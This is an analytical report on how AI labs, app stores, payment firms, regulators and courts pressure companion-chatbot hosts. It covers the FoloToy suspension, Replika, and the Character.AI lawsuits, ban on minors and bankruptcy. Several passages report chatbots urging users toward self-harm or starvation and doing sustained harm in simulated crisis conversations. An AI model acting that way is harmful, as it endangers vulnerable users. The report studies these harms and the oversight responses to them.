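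The FoloToy case also shows that cutting off a host can reduce harm even when nearly everyone keeps using the product. The bear was back within two weeks, so most conversations probably continued, and any lasting benefit came from making them safer. A lab that wants this result should care about what the host fixes as well as whether it leaves.

### Whether labs act faster to protect revenue

Project December's year is the time from launch to enforcement, while Windsurf's five days is the notice it received, so comparing them doesn't show that labs care more about money than users. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy is the fastest case in the table, measured from publicity to action. By contrast, Anthropic let people use subscriptions in OpenCode for months before it blocked this.

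A fair comparison needs at least three dates for each case: when the breach began, when the lab learned of it and when the lab acted. The first interval shows how well the lab monitors its customers, and the second shows how willing it is to act. For FoloToy, the public knows when PIRG published and when OpenAI acted, but not when the bear first had such a conversation or whether anyone had warned OpenAI earlier.

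Even with all three dates, a difference in speed wouldn't prove a difference in motive, because safety breaches are often harder to confirm. A better comparison would use rules that are equally easy to check, such as Anthropic's rule that consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI. If Anthropic ignored known breaches of that rule for months but blocked unauthorised subscription tools within days, it would be fair to say it put revenue first.

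"Protecting revenue" is also a poor description of some of these cases. Windsurf wanted to pay for more access to Claude, and Anthropic gave up immediate sales to avoid supplying a rival. Suspending FoloToy probably protected OpenAI's reputation as well as children, and it can't have cost OpenAI much.

None of the known cases shows whether a lab would cut off a host that brought in a lot of money and harmed its users. AI Dungeon comes closest, since it was a prominent customer and OpenAI demanded a fix without ending its access. But OpenAI also gave Rohrer a chance to make changes, so the AI Dungeon case doesn't show that OpenAI favoured the larger host.

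The public record probably also overrepresents commercial disputes. A coding company that loses access to Claude has to explain to thousands of paying programmers why their tool has changed, and its chief executive may complain in public. But a companion host that loses access over sexual content has a strong incentive to change models quietly. Labs could be cutting off hundreds of such hosts a year without anyone else noticing.

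### What labs publish about suspensions

Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day, according to its transparency site. People appealed against about 52,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 of those, or roughly 3 per cent.

The total is large, but it doesn't separate people with personal chat accounts from companies that serve the public. A ban on a spammer's new account counts the same as a ban on a companion app with a million users. If Anthropic had banned 500 companion hosts, they would make up about 0.03 per cent of the total.

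OpenAI describes individual cases in its reports on malicious use. In October 2025, it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, mainly groups using its models for things like fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. The reports are useful for understanding those threats, but a host with poor filters, such as a toymaker, is a different kind of case. OpenAI also publishes the number of reports it files about suspected child abuse material, but neither source shows how many hosts it has suspended.

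These figures leave out most of what someone would need to judge how a lab treats hosts. A lab could publish a more useful report without naming any host. It would count only customers that serve other people, and give the number of warnings, suspensions and reinstatements for each type of breach. It would also include rough user numbers, how long the lab took to act, and whether the lab or an outsider found the problem.

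Labs have some reasons for secrecy. Detailed figures could help hosts work out which breaches go unnoticed, and a category with few hosts might reveal who they were. Publishing ranges twice a year would avoid most of these problems. Hosts that return under another name, as FoloToy may have done, would still be hard to count because the lab would have to recognise them.

### The argument from deterrence

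A lab could reply that the lack of public cases is a good sign. If hosts believe they will lose their model over a breach, they will follow the rules, leaving few breaches to punish. Many problems may end with a private warning. OpenAI's automated system for risky GPT-5 requests, for example, warns customers before it removes their access. Latitude added its filter without losing GPT-3, so the threat of losing access can be enough to make a host comply.

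This is plausible, particularly for a coding tool that would lose business without the best models. It is less convincing for a roleplay host that can switch models in an afternoon. The toy cases also give reason for doubt. A year after OpenAI's highly publicised suspension of FoloToy, Alilo's toy rabbit was still failing PIRG's tests and Contixo was selling a toy cat that it said ran on ChatGPT. But these cases may not show how direct customers respond, because a threat to close accounts wouldn't have worried either company much if neither was buying directly from OpenAI.

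If a lab cuts off few hosts, nearly all of them may be following its rules, or the lab may rarely check. To find out which, the lab, or preferably an outside group with the lab's customer list, could audit 100 randomly chosen companion hosts by testing them as ordinary users. If five were breaking the rules, the true rate would probably be between about 2 and 11 per cent. If 50 were, the lab couldn't credibly claim that its rules were deterring much.

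An audit would still not show why the compliant hosts complied, since some would have behaved well anyway. A lab could measure deterrence by randomly choosing half of its companion hosts, warning them that testers will visit within three months and that they will lose access for serious breaches, and then testing both halves. If a fifth of the unwarned hosts broke the rules, about 200 hosts in each group would give a good chance of detecting a fall to a tenth among the warned hosts. The lab should also count the hosts that left after the warning and test them on their new models, because a host that moves its unsafe chatbot to another model would otherwise look like a success.

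## Who else can make a host change, and does it work?

A lab loses its leverage over a host that switches to another developer's model. App stores, payment companies, regulators and courts keep theirs because they can affect a host's sales, users or assets whichever model it runs. But each can reach only some hosts. Pressure from courts and regulators led to the biggest known change, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. Some of those minors then looked for less careful sites.

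### App stores

Apple and Google can reject an app, remove it, give it a higher age rating or demand changes before they approve an update. Removal stops new downloads and sales through the store, but people who already have the app can usually keep using it. Apple's rules ban overtly sexual material, and Google's rules ban AI apps meant mainly for sexual gratification. Google also requires AI apps to let users report offensive output.

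*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 events that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions. One was the removal of SpicyChat, a roleplay service, from Apple's iOS. People could still reach SpicyChat by other routes, so the removal made it harder to find but didn't shut it down.

Talkie disappeared from Apple's American store in December 2024. The South China Morning Post reported that MiniMax, its owner, cited unspecified technical reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the app's content contributed to the removal. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart still brought in millions of dollars the following year.

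App stores have the most power over hosts that need a mass audience on phones, but little over JanitorAI or Seewa AI, which people can open in a browser. A higher age rating also does little unless parents have set up controls on the phone. That may change in California, where a 2025 law requires app stores and operating systems to give apps a user's age bracket from January 2027. A host could then no longer claim it didn't know a user was 13.

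### Card networks and payment processors

Visa and Mastercard set rules for the businesses that accept their cards. Payment processors such as Stripe apply those rules and often add their own. Stripe refuses to process payments for pornography, including AI-generated material, so explicit sites tend to use specialist processors that charge more.

Card networks can act quickly. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub within a week of a New York Times column about abuse videos on the site. Days later, Pornhub removed most of its videos because unverified users had uploaded them.

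The clearest AI case is Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models. Civitai tightened its content rules in the spring of 2025 under pressure from payment companies, but its card processor still dropped it that May. Civitai stayed online and turned to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. Public examples involving chatbot hosts are much harder to find, perhaps because a host that loses its processor has reason to replace it quietly.

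Some hosts barely depend on card payments. Venice takes cryptocurrency for model access. Talkie gets most of its income from advertising, so an advertising network could hurt it more than Visa could. Many JanitorAI users pay OpenRouter or a lab directly, so a card network that dropped JanitorAI wouldn't affect those payments.

Payment companies also concentrate on illegal or explicit content, which damages their reputation and leads to more disputed charges. A companion chatbot that never writes sexual content but mishandles a suicidal user would probably not attract their attention. Their pressure could therefore reduce illegal and explicit content on a host without making it much safer for users in a crisis.

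### What regulators have done to Replika

Regulators can fine a host, order it to check ages, or bar it from processing personal data. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority was concerned about children and emotionally fragile people, and found that Replika had no real age check.

Replika removed erotic roleplay that same month, for users everywhere. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users described mourning a companion that was still there but no longer seemed the same. In March, after protests, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The Italian authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, more than two years after its first order. The fine is roughly a fifth of Replika's annual revenue, by Sacra's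 estimate.

One country's order thus seems to have changed the product worldwide, although Luka may have had other reasons. But existing users got erotic roleplay back within weeks, and the authority still found fault with Replika's age checks when it fined Luka.

### The law in late 2026

Most of the new rules place duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. A lab has to comply when it runs its own chatbot, but usually not when it only sells a model to a host.

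| Place | Rule or action | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| California | Companion chatbot act, in force since January 2026 | Host, or a lab offering its own companion |
| United States | Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Both had to answer questions |
| United States | GUARD Act (proposal) | Mainly the host, but some offences would cover developers |
| United States | AI LEAD Act (proposal) | Both |
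| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act | Host |
| Italy | Data protection law, used against Replika | Whoever decides how to use the data, usually the host |
| Australia | Online safety codes | Mainly the host, with separate duties for app stores and sites that distribute models |
| China | Measures on humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026 | Provider of the service, which may also be the lab |

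California's act requires a companion host to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. This goes further than OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies, which don't require a host to show a helpline. The host must also make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

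The act requires the host to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots* summarises the act more broadly, as outlawing the exposure of minors to sexual content, but the act doesn't clearly cover written erotic roleplay. Its duties also apply only when the host knows that the user is a minor, so a host can avoid them by never asking users' ages.

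The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from them and protect children. The seven included Character.AI and Snap as well as OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The commission can compel answers through the inquiry, but it would have to bring a separate case to make a company change its product.

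Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue the developer over a defective design. A host would also be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Of all these rules and proposals, the AI LEAD Act would do the most to hold a lab responsible for a model it sells.

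In Britain, Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms and internet providers stop serving a site. Ofcom is investigating whether one of the larger companion services complied with the age-check rules, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

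But Parliament wrote the act mainly for social media, search engines and pornography. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Bureau that the act left "a lot of gaps" around companion chatbots. Ofcom may be able to act when a chatbot encourages self-harm or shows pornography to a child, but designing a chatbot to be manipulative or addictive isn't illegal. In June 2026, the government was considering age limits for chatbots and restrictions on addictive design.

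Regulators also have trouble enforcing fines against foreign operators. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, and 4chan refused to pay. A one-person companion site abroad could do the same, and Ofcom probably wouldn't go to court to have such a small site blocked.

In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner demanded that four companion companies, including Character.AI and Chai, explain how they protect children. Since March 2026, industry codes have required companion services to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. Fines can reach A$49.5 million. Laws like Australia's and Britain's change what hosts do, as JanitorAI's age checks show, but only within those countries. Even there, a teenager may be able to get around the checks with a virtual private network.

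China has gone furthest. Yuan and colleagues describe measures that five state agencies issued on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The measures forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. Providers must also intervene when a user is at risk, give notice before ending a service, and let users copy their data.

Several large Chinese companies restricted or shut down the companions users had created, while others made adjustments and kept operating. The measures didn't require any particular kind of withdrawal, so users argued about whether to blame the state or the company. Yuan and colleagues take no position on what caused any one company's decision.

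### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Courts can order a company to pay damages, and in some cases to change its product. But the cost of a lawsuit and the documents it may reveal can put pressure on a company long before a trial.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida on 22 October 2024, alleging that its app caused the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google, Alphabet and Character.AI's two founders. Families in other states later filed their own suits, including in Texas that December and in Colorado in September 2025. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, the private suits alleged that the chatbots manipulated and isolated children and exposed them to sexual and violent material.

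The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies and that the app wasn't a product under product liability law. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age verification, rather than ideas expressed in it.

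Other hosts may have a strong free-speech defence for a villain's dialogue but a weaker one for failing to check ages or provide a way to report abuse. The host decides whether to offer these safeguards, whichever model it rents.

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, had worked at Google before starting the company. In 2024 they returned with dozens of employees as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services didn't amount to aiding wrongdoing.

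Conway dismissed Alphabet from the case but kept Google in it. One theory she allowed was that Google had supplied a component of the product. A component maker can be liable if the part is defective or if the maker played a substantial role in integrating it into the finished product. The same argument could apply to a lab that supplies a model to a companion app, but it would be harder to win against a lab that had only sold API access, because Google had much closer ties to Character.AI. The other theory, that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI, depends partly on what a company knew. If courts applied it to ordinary labs, some labs might decide it was safer not to look closely at their customers.

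No trial tested these theories. All parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. The settlement covered numerous claimants, and a California court approved it in July. The Florida case ended on 15 October and the Texas case six days later. The terms aren't on the public docket, so outsiders don't know what Google paid, if anything. According to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October 2026.

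States have continued to sue. Kentucky alleges that in conversations from 2025, characters urged users to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi couldn't reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, after Character.ai had added safety measures, but one journalist's test can't show that the problem has gone.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight more states did so on 14 October. These suits concern OpenAI's own conduct as the provider of ChatGPT, so they won't necessarily settle whether a lab is responsible for what a third-party host does with its model.

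### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, a year and a week after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would shrink over time. Fortune (2025) reports that the company promised a new age-checking system and said teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. The company said it was responding to regulators, safety experts and parents.

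By the company's later account, the change took a little longer than planned. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had spent "several months" from October 2025 restricting minors' chats before ending them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*).

Even then, the ban didn't reach every minor. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, describes enforcement as weak and says it was easy to sign up with a false age, though its evidence that minors still got in is anecdotal. In the bankruptcy case, state attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts, out of more than 21 million, whose owners had declared themselves under 18. That count excludes minors who claimed to be adults.

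The ban doesn't seem to have ruined the company's income. Revenue was $5.3 million in August 2026, nine months after the deadline, according to Adams's declaration. That was the highest monthly figure on record, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. The company had about 12 million monthly users, so it earned about 44 cents per user, more than three times the figure implied by Sacra's 2025 estimate. It had also spent more on marketing and added advertising and in-app purchases, so it might have earned still more if it had kept teenagers. But a large host evidently can give up its youngest users and keep growing its revenue.

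### Bankruptcy and the sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It was losing $8–9 million a month by then.

Lawsuits can't fully explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits in the first eight months of 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so Character.AI would have lost at least $4 million a month even without legal costs. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) also reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without those costs. But Character.AI needed investors to cover such losses, and according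 to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators scared them off.

The sale gave the states another chance to set conditions. Smirks and Pangs, an investment-backed company, offered $10 million for the app and its users' data. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale because the data included children's intimate conversations. They had earlier asked that any buyer honour users' privacy opt-outs.

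Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This condition met one of the attorneys general's main objections, though Character.ai doesn't credit them with it. Adults' accounts and chat histories will go to the buyer. The sale still needed the court's approval, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

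If the judge approves the sale, the app will outlast the company that the families sued, so a host's bankruptcy doesn't necessarily remove its chatbot from the market. Buyers in this kind of sale can usually take a company's assets free of its old debts, but the new owner would still have to obey the law and could face suits over its own conduct.

### Where the users went

Many teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives to Character.AI, according to the Bureau, and small developers went there to recruit them. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI, keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages and also promotes the site on Discord. Minh Luong said users from Character.AI communities came to OpenCharacter "almost immediately". Luong got the first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit posts and paying a few TikTok influencers, and says the site grew to 100,000.

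Some of these sites are worse for teenagers. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one that was looking for a suicide partner. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented Garcia, called the competition for Character.AI's former users "a race to the bottom".

Users banned from Character.AI had plenty of other sites to go to, but how many went is unknown. UK visits to 110 companion sites totalled 46–91 million a month, which would come from about 1.5 to 3 million people if a typical visitor came once a day. That figure is a total, not an increase since the ban, and it includes adults and people who had never used Character.AI. OpenCharacter's 100,000 users would be less than 1 per cent of Character.AI's 12 million even if all of them had come from there.

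Reddit may be a better place to interrupt this recruitment than the sites themselves. A solo developer can build a companion chatbot in weeks, but finding users is harder, and these developers found many of theirs in the same few communities. If moderators removed these promotions from pages popular with teenagers, new sites would at least grow more slowly.

Some people don't look for another site, or don't find one they like. After the Chinese rules took effect, Yuan and colleagues found users saving their conversations, moving to other services and trying to rebuild their companions on their own computers. Companions recreated from saved conversations often didn't feel the same, and running one locally took equipment and skills that many users lacked. The study covered 89 posts and the discussions beneath them, too few to show how common each response was.

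The Chinese measures applied nationwide, so users who switched to another domestic service were still under the same rules. A lawsuit against one company, by contrast, doesn't stop its competitors from taking on its users.

### The harm of losing a companion

Taking a companion away can hurt people. Do and colleagues examined Reddit posts from around the time of disruptions, including Character.AI's ban, on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterward. The distress tended to be worse when users lost more of what had sustained the relationship, or when the company did little to help them through the change.

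These are changes in what communities wrote, so they don't show that the same individuals became ill. People who are upset have more reason to post, and someone who quietly stopped using the app and felt better wouldn't appear in the data. But a rise in suicidal expression is serious enough that a host should plan for it.

Researchers who describe these harms may still support age limits. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls Character.AI's ban "a much-needed intervention", though several users described it as "absolute hell". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, some users supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing a source of comfort and creativity altogether. They wanted time to adjust and something to replace it.

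Character.AI gave its users 27 days' notice and reduced their daily allowance over that time. This was better than a sudden cut-off, but very short notice for someone who had come to rely on a companion during a bad year. A lab that cuts off a host may give users no warning, so the harm of abruptly losing a companion counts against lab enforcement too.

### How these powers compare with a lab's

| Who acts | Example | Speed | Reach | Main ways round it |
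|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | OpenAI and FoloToy | One day after PIRG's report | That lab's models | Another model or seller |
| App store | Apple and SpicyChat | Unknown | One kind of phone | Website, another store |
| Payment company | Civitai's card processor | Card sales stop at once | Card income | Another processor, cryptocurrency, advertising |
| Regulator | Italy and Replika | Weeks for the product, two years for the fine | One country, sometimes more | Operating from abroad, blocking one country |
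| Court | Garcia and Character.AI | 13 months to the ban's deadline | The company and perhaps its partners | Settlement, bankruptcy, having no assets |

A lab can act faster than a court or most regulators, and without the proof a judge would require. But Character.AI could not have escaped Garcia's suit by changing models. By 2026 the company was running modified open-weight models on rented computers, so no lab could have forced the ban by threatening to cut it off.

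Governments act more slowly than app stores and card processors, but they have more effect on what the host builds. California can require a crisis procedure and Australia can require an age check, and the host must keep them when it switches models. App stores and card processors could enforce the same requirements but have mostly focused on sexual content.

All these powers work best on large companies with something to lose. Character.AI had investors, an app in both stores and millions of customers who paid or viewed ads. Seewa AI has so little revenue that few lawyers would sue it, and Ofcom would gain little by fining it. If such a site rents its model, the lab or aggregator supplying it may have more power over the site because it can easily close the account, but only until the developer switches to another seller.

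### Whether the ban did more good than harm

The effect of Character.AI's ban on minors depends on what they did next. Some lied about their age and carried on as before. Others moved to another companion, and the rest stopped, perhaps after trying the app's videos and stories. Those who lied add nothing to the change in harm. If the companions that people moved to were r times as harmful as Character.AI, total harm fell only if:

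number who stopped > number who moved × (r − 1)

Suppose that out of 100 teenagers, 40 lied about their age and stayed, 30 moved to other sites and 30 stopped using chatbots. If the new sites were twice as harmful as the original, the ban would not have changed total harm. If they were three times as harmful, it would have raised total harm by 30 per cent.

In the crisis study by Liao, Lim and colleagues, Character.AI's three characters did sustained harm in 88 per cent of conversations on average. A site that did so in every conversation would be only 1.14 times as harmful on that measure, so the ban would reduce harm overall if just five of the 100 teenagers stopped and 30 moved to such a site. This calculation favours the ban, because two conversations can both count as sustained harm even when one is far more dangerous. The simulated users were also all in crisis, unlike the users in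 most real conversations.

The calculation leaves out the distress of losing a companion, any comfort it had provided, and the children who never start. A 13-year-old who first hears of Character.AI in 2027 won't have a companion there to grieve for or replace, unless they lie about their age. The teenagers harmed by the ban are mostly those who were already attached, while its benefit can grow each year as younger children reach the age when they might have joined.

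On balance, the ban probably reduced harm to minors, mainly because many teenagers are unlikely to go to much trouble to find an obscure site. But nobody has published data that would confirm this. Researchers could recruit families who agree to share records of app and website use from a teenager's phone, then follow both heavy and light users through the next such ban. They should also ask about sleep, loneliness and thoughts of self-harm, since a teenager who spends no time on companion chatbots isn't necessarily doing better.

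The ban did nothing for adults. Rules such as California's crisis procedure are much less likely to displace them, because they can keep the companion while the host makes it safer, and few people would leave an app because it showed them a helpline number.

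## Does demand from hosts change what labs build and allow?

Labs have loosened some settings to suit hosts, but there is little evidence that companion hosts have led any lab to train a less careful model. The hosts that spend the most with labs probably sell coding tools, and they have no obvious reason to ask for riskier companion chatbots. The labs' best-known moves towards companionship and adult content seem to have come from their own plans and users.

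### Four kinds of influence

A lab might overlook a large customer's breach of its rules because it fears losing the revenue. It might loosen its settings because hosts ask it to, or relax a rule because a more permissive rival is winning hosts' business. Hosts could also make a lab more careful, if the public blames the lab for harm done through their chatbots.

Labs rarely explain their decisions in detail, and a change that suits hosts may have another cause. The table lists what would count as good evidence.

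| Influence | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue the lab fears losing | The lab excuses large hosts for breaches that cost small hosts their access | The lab cuts off a large host over safety |
| Hosts' requests | The lab loosens a setting and gives hosts' requests as the reason | The lab refuses a common request for years |
| Permissive rivals | The lab relaxes a rule after losing hosts, and internal messages mention the rival | Rivals relax a rule and the lab doesn't follow |
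| Blame for harm through hosts | The lab tightens its rules for all hosts and names the incident | Repeated scandals leave the rules unchanged |

### Which labs earn money from companions

People use different labs' models for very different things. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up over 80 per cent of token use for Anthropic's models on OpenRouter in 2025, and roleplay made up very little. The mix for DeepSeek's models was almost the opposite.

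| Lab | Main uses on OpenRouter in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| xAI | Programming, often over 80%, with more roleplay from late November |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, 29% each by late 2025 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Programming, 40–60% |
| Google | Mixed, including programming (about 18%) and science (about 10%) |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two-thirds |

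Anthropic and Alibaba therefore had little to lose on OpenRouter from a strict policy on companions, while DeepSeek could have lost most of its traffic there. But that traffic was worth little. DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025. If two-thirds of those tokens went to roleplay and chat, that share would have cost about $2.9 million at 30 cents per million tokens. Output tokens cost more than 30 cents per million, but some of the use was free, and other providers that ran the open weights kept what they charged.

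The two-thirds figure probably includes a lot of casual chat. Roleplay made up only about a third of the tokens on all Chinese open-weight models, and DeepSeek handled more than half of those tokens. Programming's share of DeepSeek's use was also rising by late summer 2025, so the mix may be different now.

Companion hosts spend little compared with a leading lab's revenue. According to Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, for a combined $26.1 billion. That was 74 per cent of its revenue, which puts the total at about $35 billion. Character.AI's computing costs in 2026 ran at about $84 million a year. If it had spent all of that on Claude, it would have provided about 0.24 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

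MiniMax has a more direct stake because it owns Talkie, though the share of its revenue that comes from consumers has been falling. Any lab that charges by the token also has a mild financial incentive to favor long conversations, even when the host loses money on them.

### What Anthropic's filing shows about large customers

Anthropic applied to list its shares on 26 October 2026, and its filing is the best public evidence of how much a lab depends on a few customers. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts that year's revenue at $4.585 billion, so each customer paid about $550 million.

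Both may be coding tools. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guess they are Cursor, a code editor, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. This is plausible because both products offer Claude and programming is Claude's main use, but neither identity is confirmed.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one customer. In 2026 its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue, and none supplied more than 10 per cent. McEachran gives the period as January to September, though the accounts in the October filing ended in June. A quarter of first-half revenue was about $4.1 billion, an average of $0.8 billion for each of the five. Large customers were therefore spending more in six months than either of the top two had spent in all of 2025, but their share of revenue fell because the rest of the business had grown even faster.

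Much of this income could disappear quickly. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and must pay for much of it no matter how little its customers use.

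Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers that commit to spending a minimum amount over several years. In June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than the $11.6 billion it had earned in the previous three months.

The cloud companies have more power over Anthropic than any host does. Amazon and Google handled 47 per cent of its sales in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. They also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these relationships could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. Amazon would have many more ways than Cursor to press Anthropic to change a rule, though it isn't known to have tried.

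### When a host is also a major customer

A host that supplies 12 per cent of a lab's revenue can still have less bargaining power than the lab, because the lab has an advantage when it can reach the host's users some other way. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic cuts off such a host, and two-thirds of the host's Claude use moves to other tools that run Claude, including Anthropic's own Claude Code. Anthropic then loses only 4 per cent of its revenue. If Claude had handled half of the host's business and a third of that business left, the host would lose about 17 per cent of its business.

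A host can improve its position by offering several models, because users who dislike one can switch to another without leaving the host. Cursor and Copilot both sell access to OpenAI's and Google's models as well as Claude, and Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, in October 2025.

The balance also depends on how much computing power the lab has to spare, because a host's threat to leave carries little weight while other customers are waiting. Anthropic was short of capacity when it reduced Windsurf's access in 2025, and it could sell what it had to someone else. It was probably still short in the third quarter of 2026, when, according to Sacra, it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

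If demand fell, Anthropic would be paying for idle computers, and large customers could ask for much more. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the technology company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

A coding host would probably use its influence to ask for lower prices, more capacity and early access to new models, none of which makes a companion chatbot more dangerous. It might also ask for fewer refusals in security work or shorter data retention, which could affect safety.

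Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models is the closest thing to a test of whether demand from hosts changes what labs allow. The company introduced the rule despite the commercial risk, but temporarily exempted some customers. Commercial pressure may have delayed the rule for those customers, but didn't prevent it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This legal form makes it easier for directors to defend turning down some revenue, but it doesn't specify how much.

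### Looser settings for developers

Hosts' wishes have most clearly affected optional filters. In September 2024, Google released two Gemini models with its adjustable safety filters off by default, explaining that developers could then choose the settings that best suited their products. This accommodated hosts, but Google didn't announce any change to the models' training for that purpose.

OpenAI has also loosened its rules on sexual content. Its 2023 rules barred developers from using its models for adult content, but its current policy has no general ban. In May 2024, it published the first Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, and said it was exploring whether to allow sexual content for adults through ChatGPT and the API. When it revised the document in February 2025, it wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode".

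OpenAI gave developers' requests as one reason to consider looser rules, but it also mentioned users' requests and didn't say which mattered more. In October 2025, it told developers of apps that run inside ChatGPT that it planned to support adult apps once it had suitable age checks.

Hosts' influence on training is harder to show. Aubakirova and colleagues write that developers have tailored their models to roleplay, for example by training them on dialogue and making their characters more consistent. Their only evidence for this is the growth in roleplay traffic. A specialist like Aion clearly builds for roleplayers, since it sells its model for that purpose. For a large lab's general model, stronger evidence would be a technical report describing training for roleplay, or staff messages about what companion hosts had asked for.

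### The labs' own companions and adult content

In an August 2025 interview, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited not putting a sexual avatar in ChatGPT as an example of a choice that put the world's interests ahead of growth. On 14 October, he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI wanted to treat adults like adults and now had better tools for dealing with mental health problems.

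Altman didn't mention hosts. OpenAI may have wanted more subscribers or worried about losing users to xAI, but both explanations are guesses.

OpenAI didn't launch the feature that December. After repeated delays, it left the project without a launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content. OpenAI's policy for hosts doesn't generally ban such content, so a host may be able to offer it to adults if the model will write it. OpenAI can then earn money from erotic roleplay without putting its name on the product, whether or not it intended this.

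xAI moved faster. In July 2025, it added animated companions to its Grok app for paying subscribers. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime character that behaved more sexually as a user's affection score rose. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, promoted the characters and later predicted that they would increase the birth rate. Since xAI first offered them only to subscribers, it presumably hoped to sell more subscriptions.

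Demand from hosts is unlikely to explain why xAI built its companions. When the companion Ani appeared, programming made up most of xAI's traffic on OpenRouter. Roleplay grew noticeably only in late November, around the time some consumer apps began offering xAI's model for free.

OpenAI was also responding to its own users when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025. Their protests reached the company directly, so it didn't need companion hosts to learn that many people wanted a warmer chatbot.

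### When misuse made labs stricter

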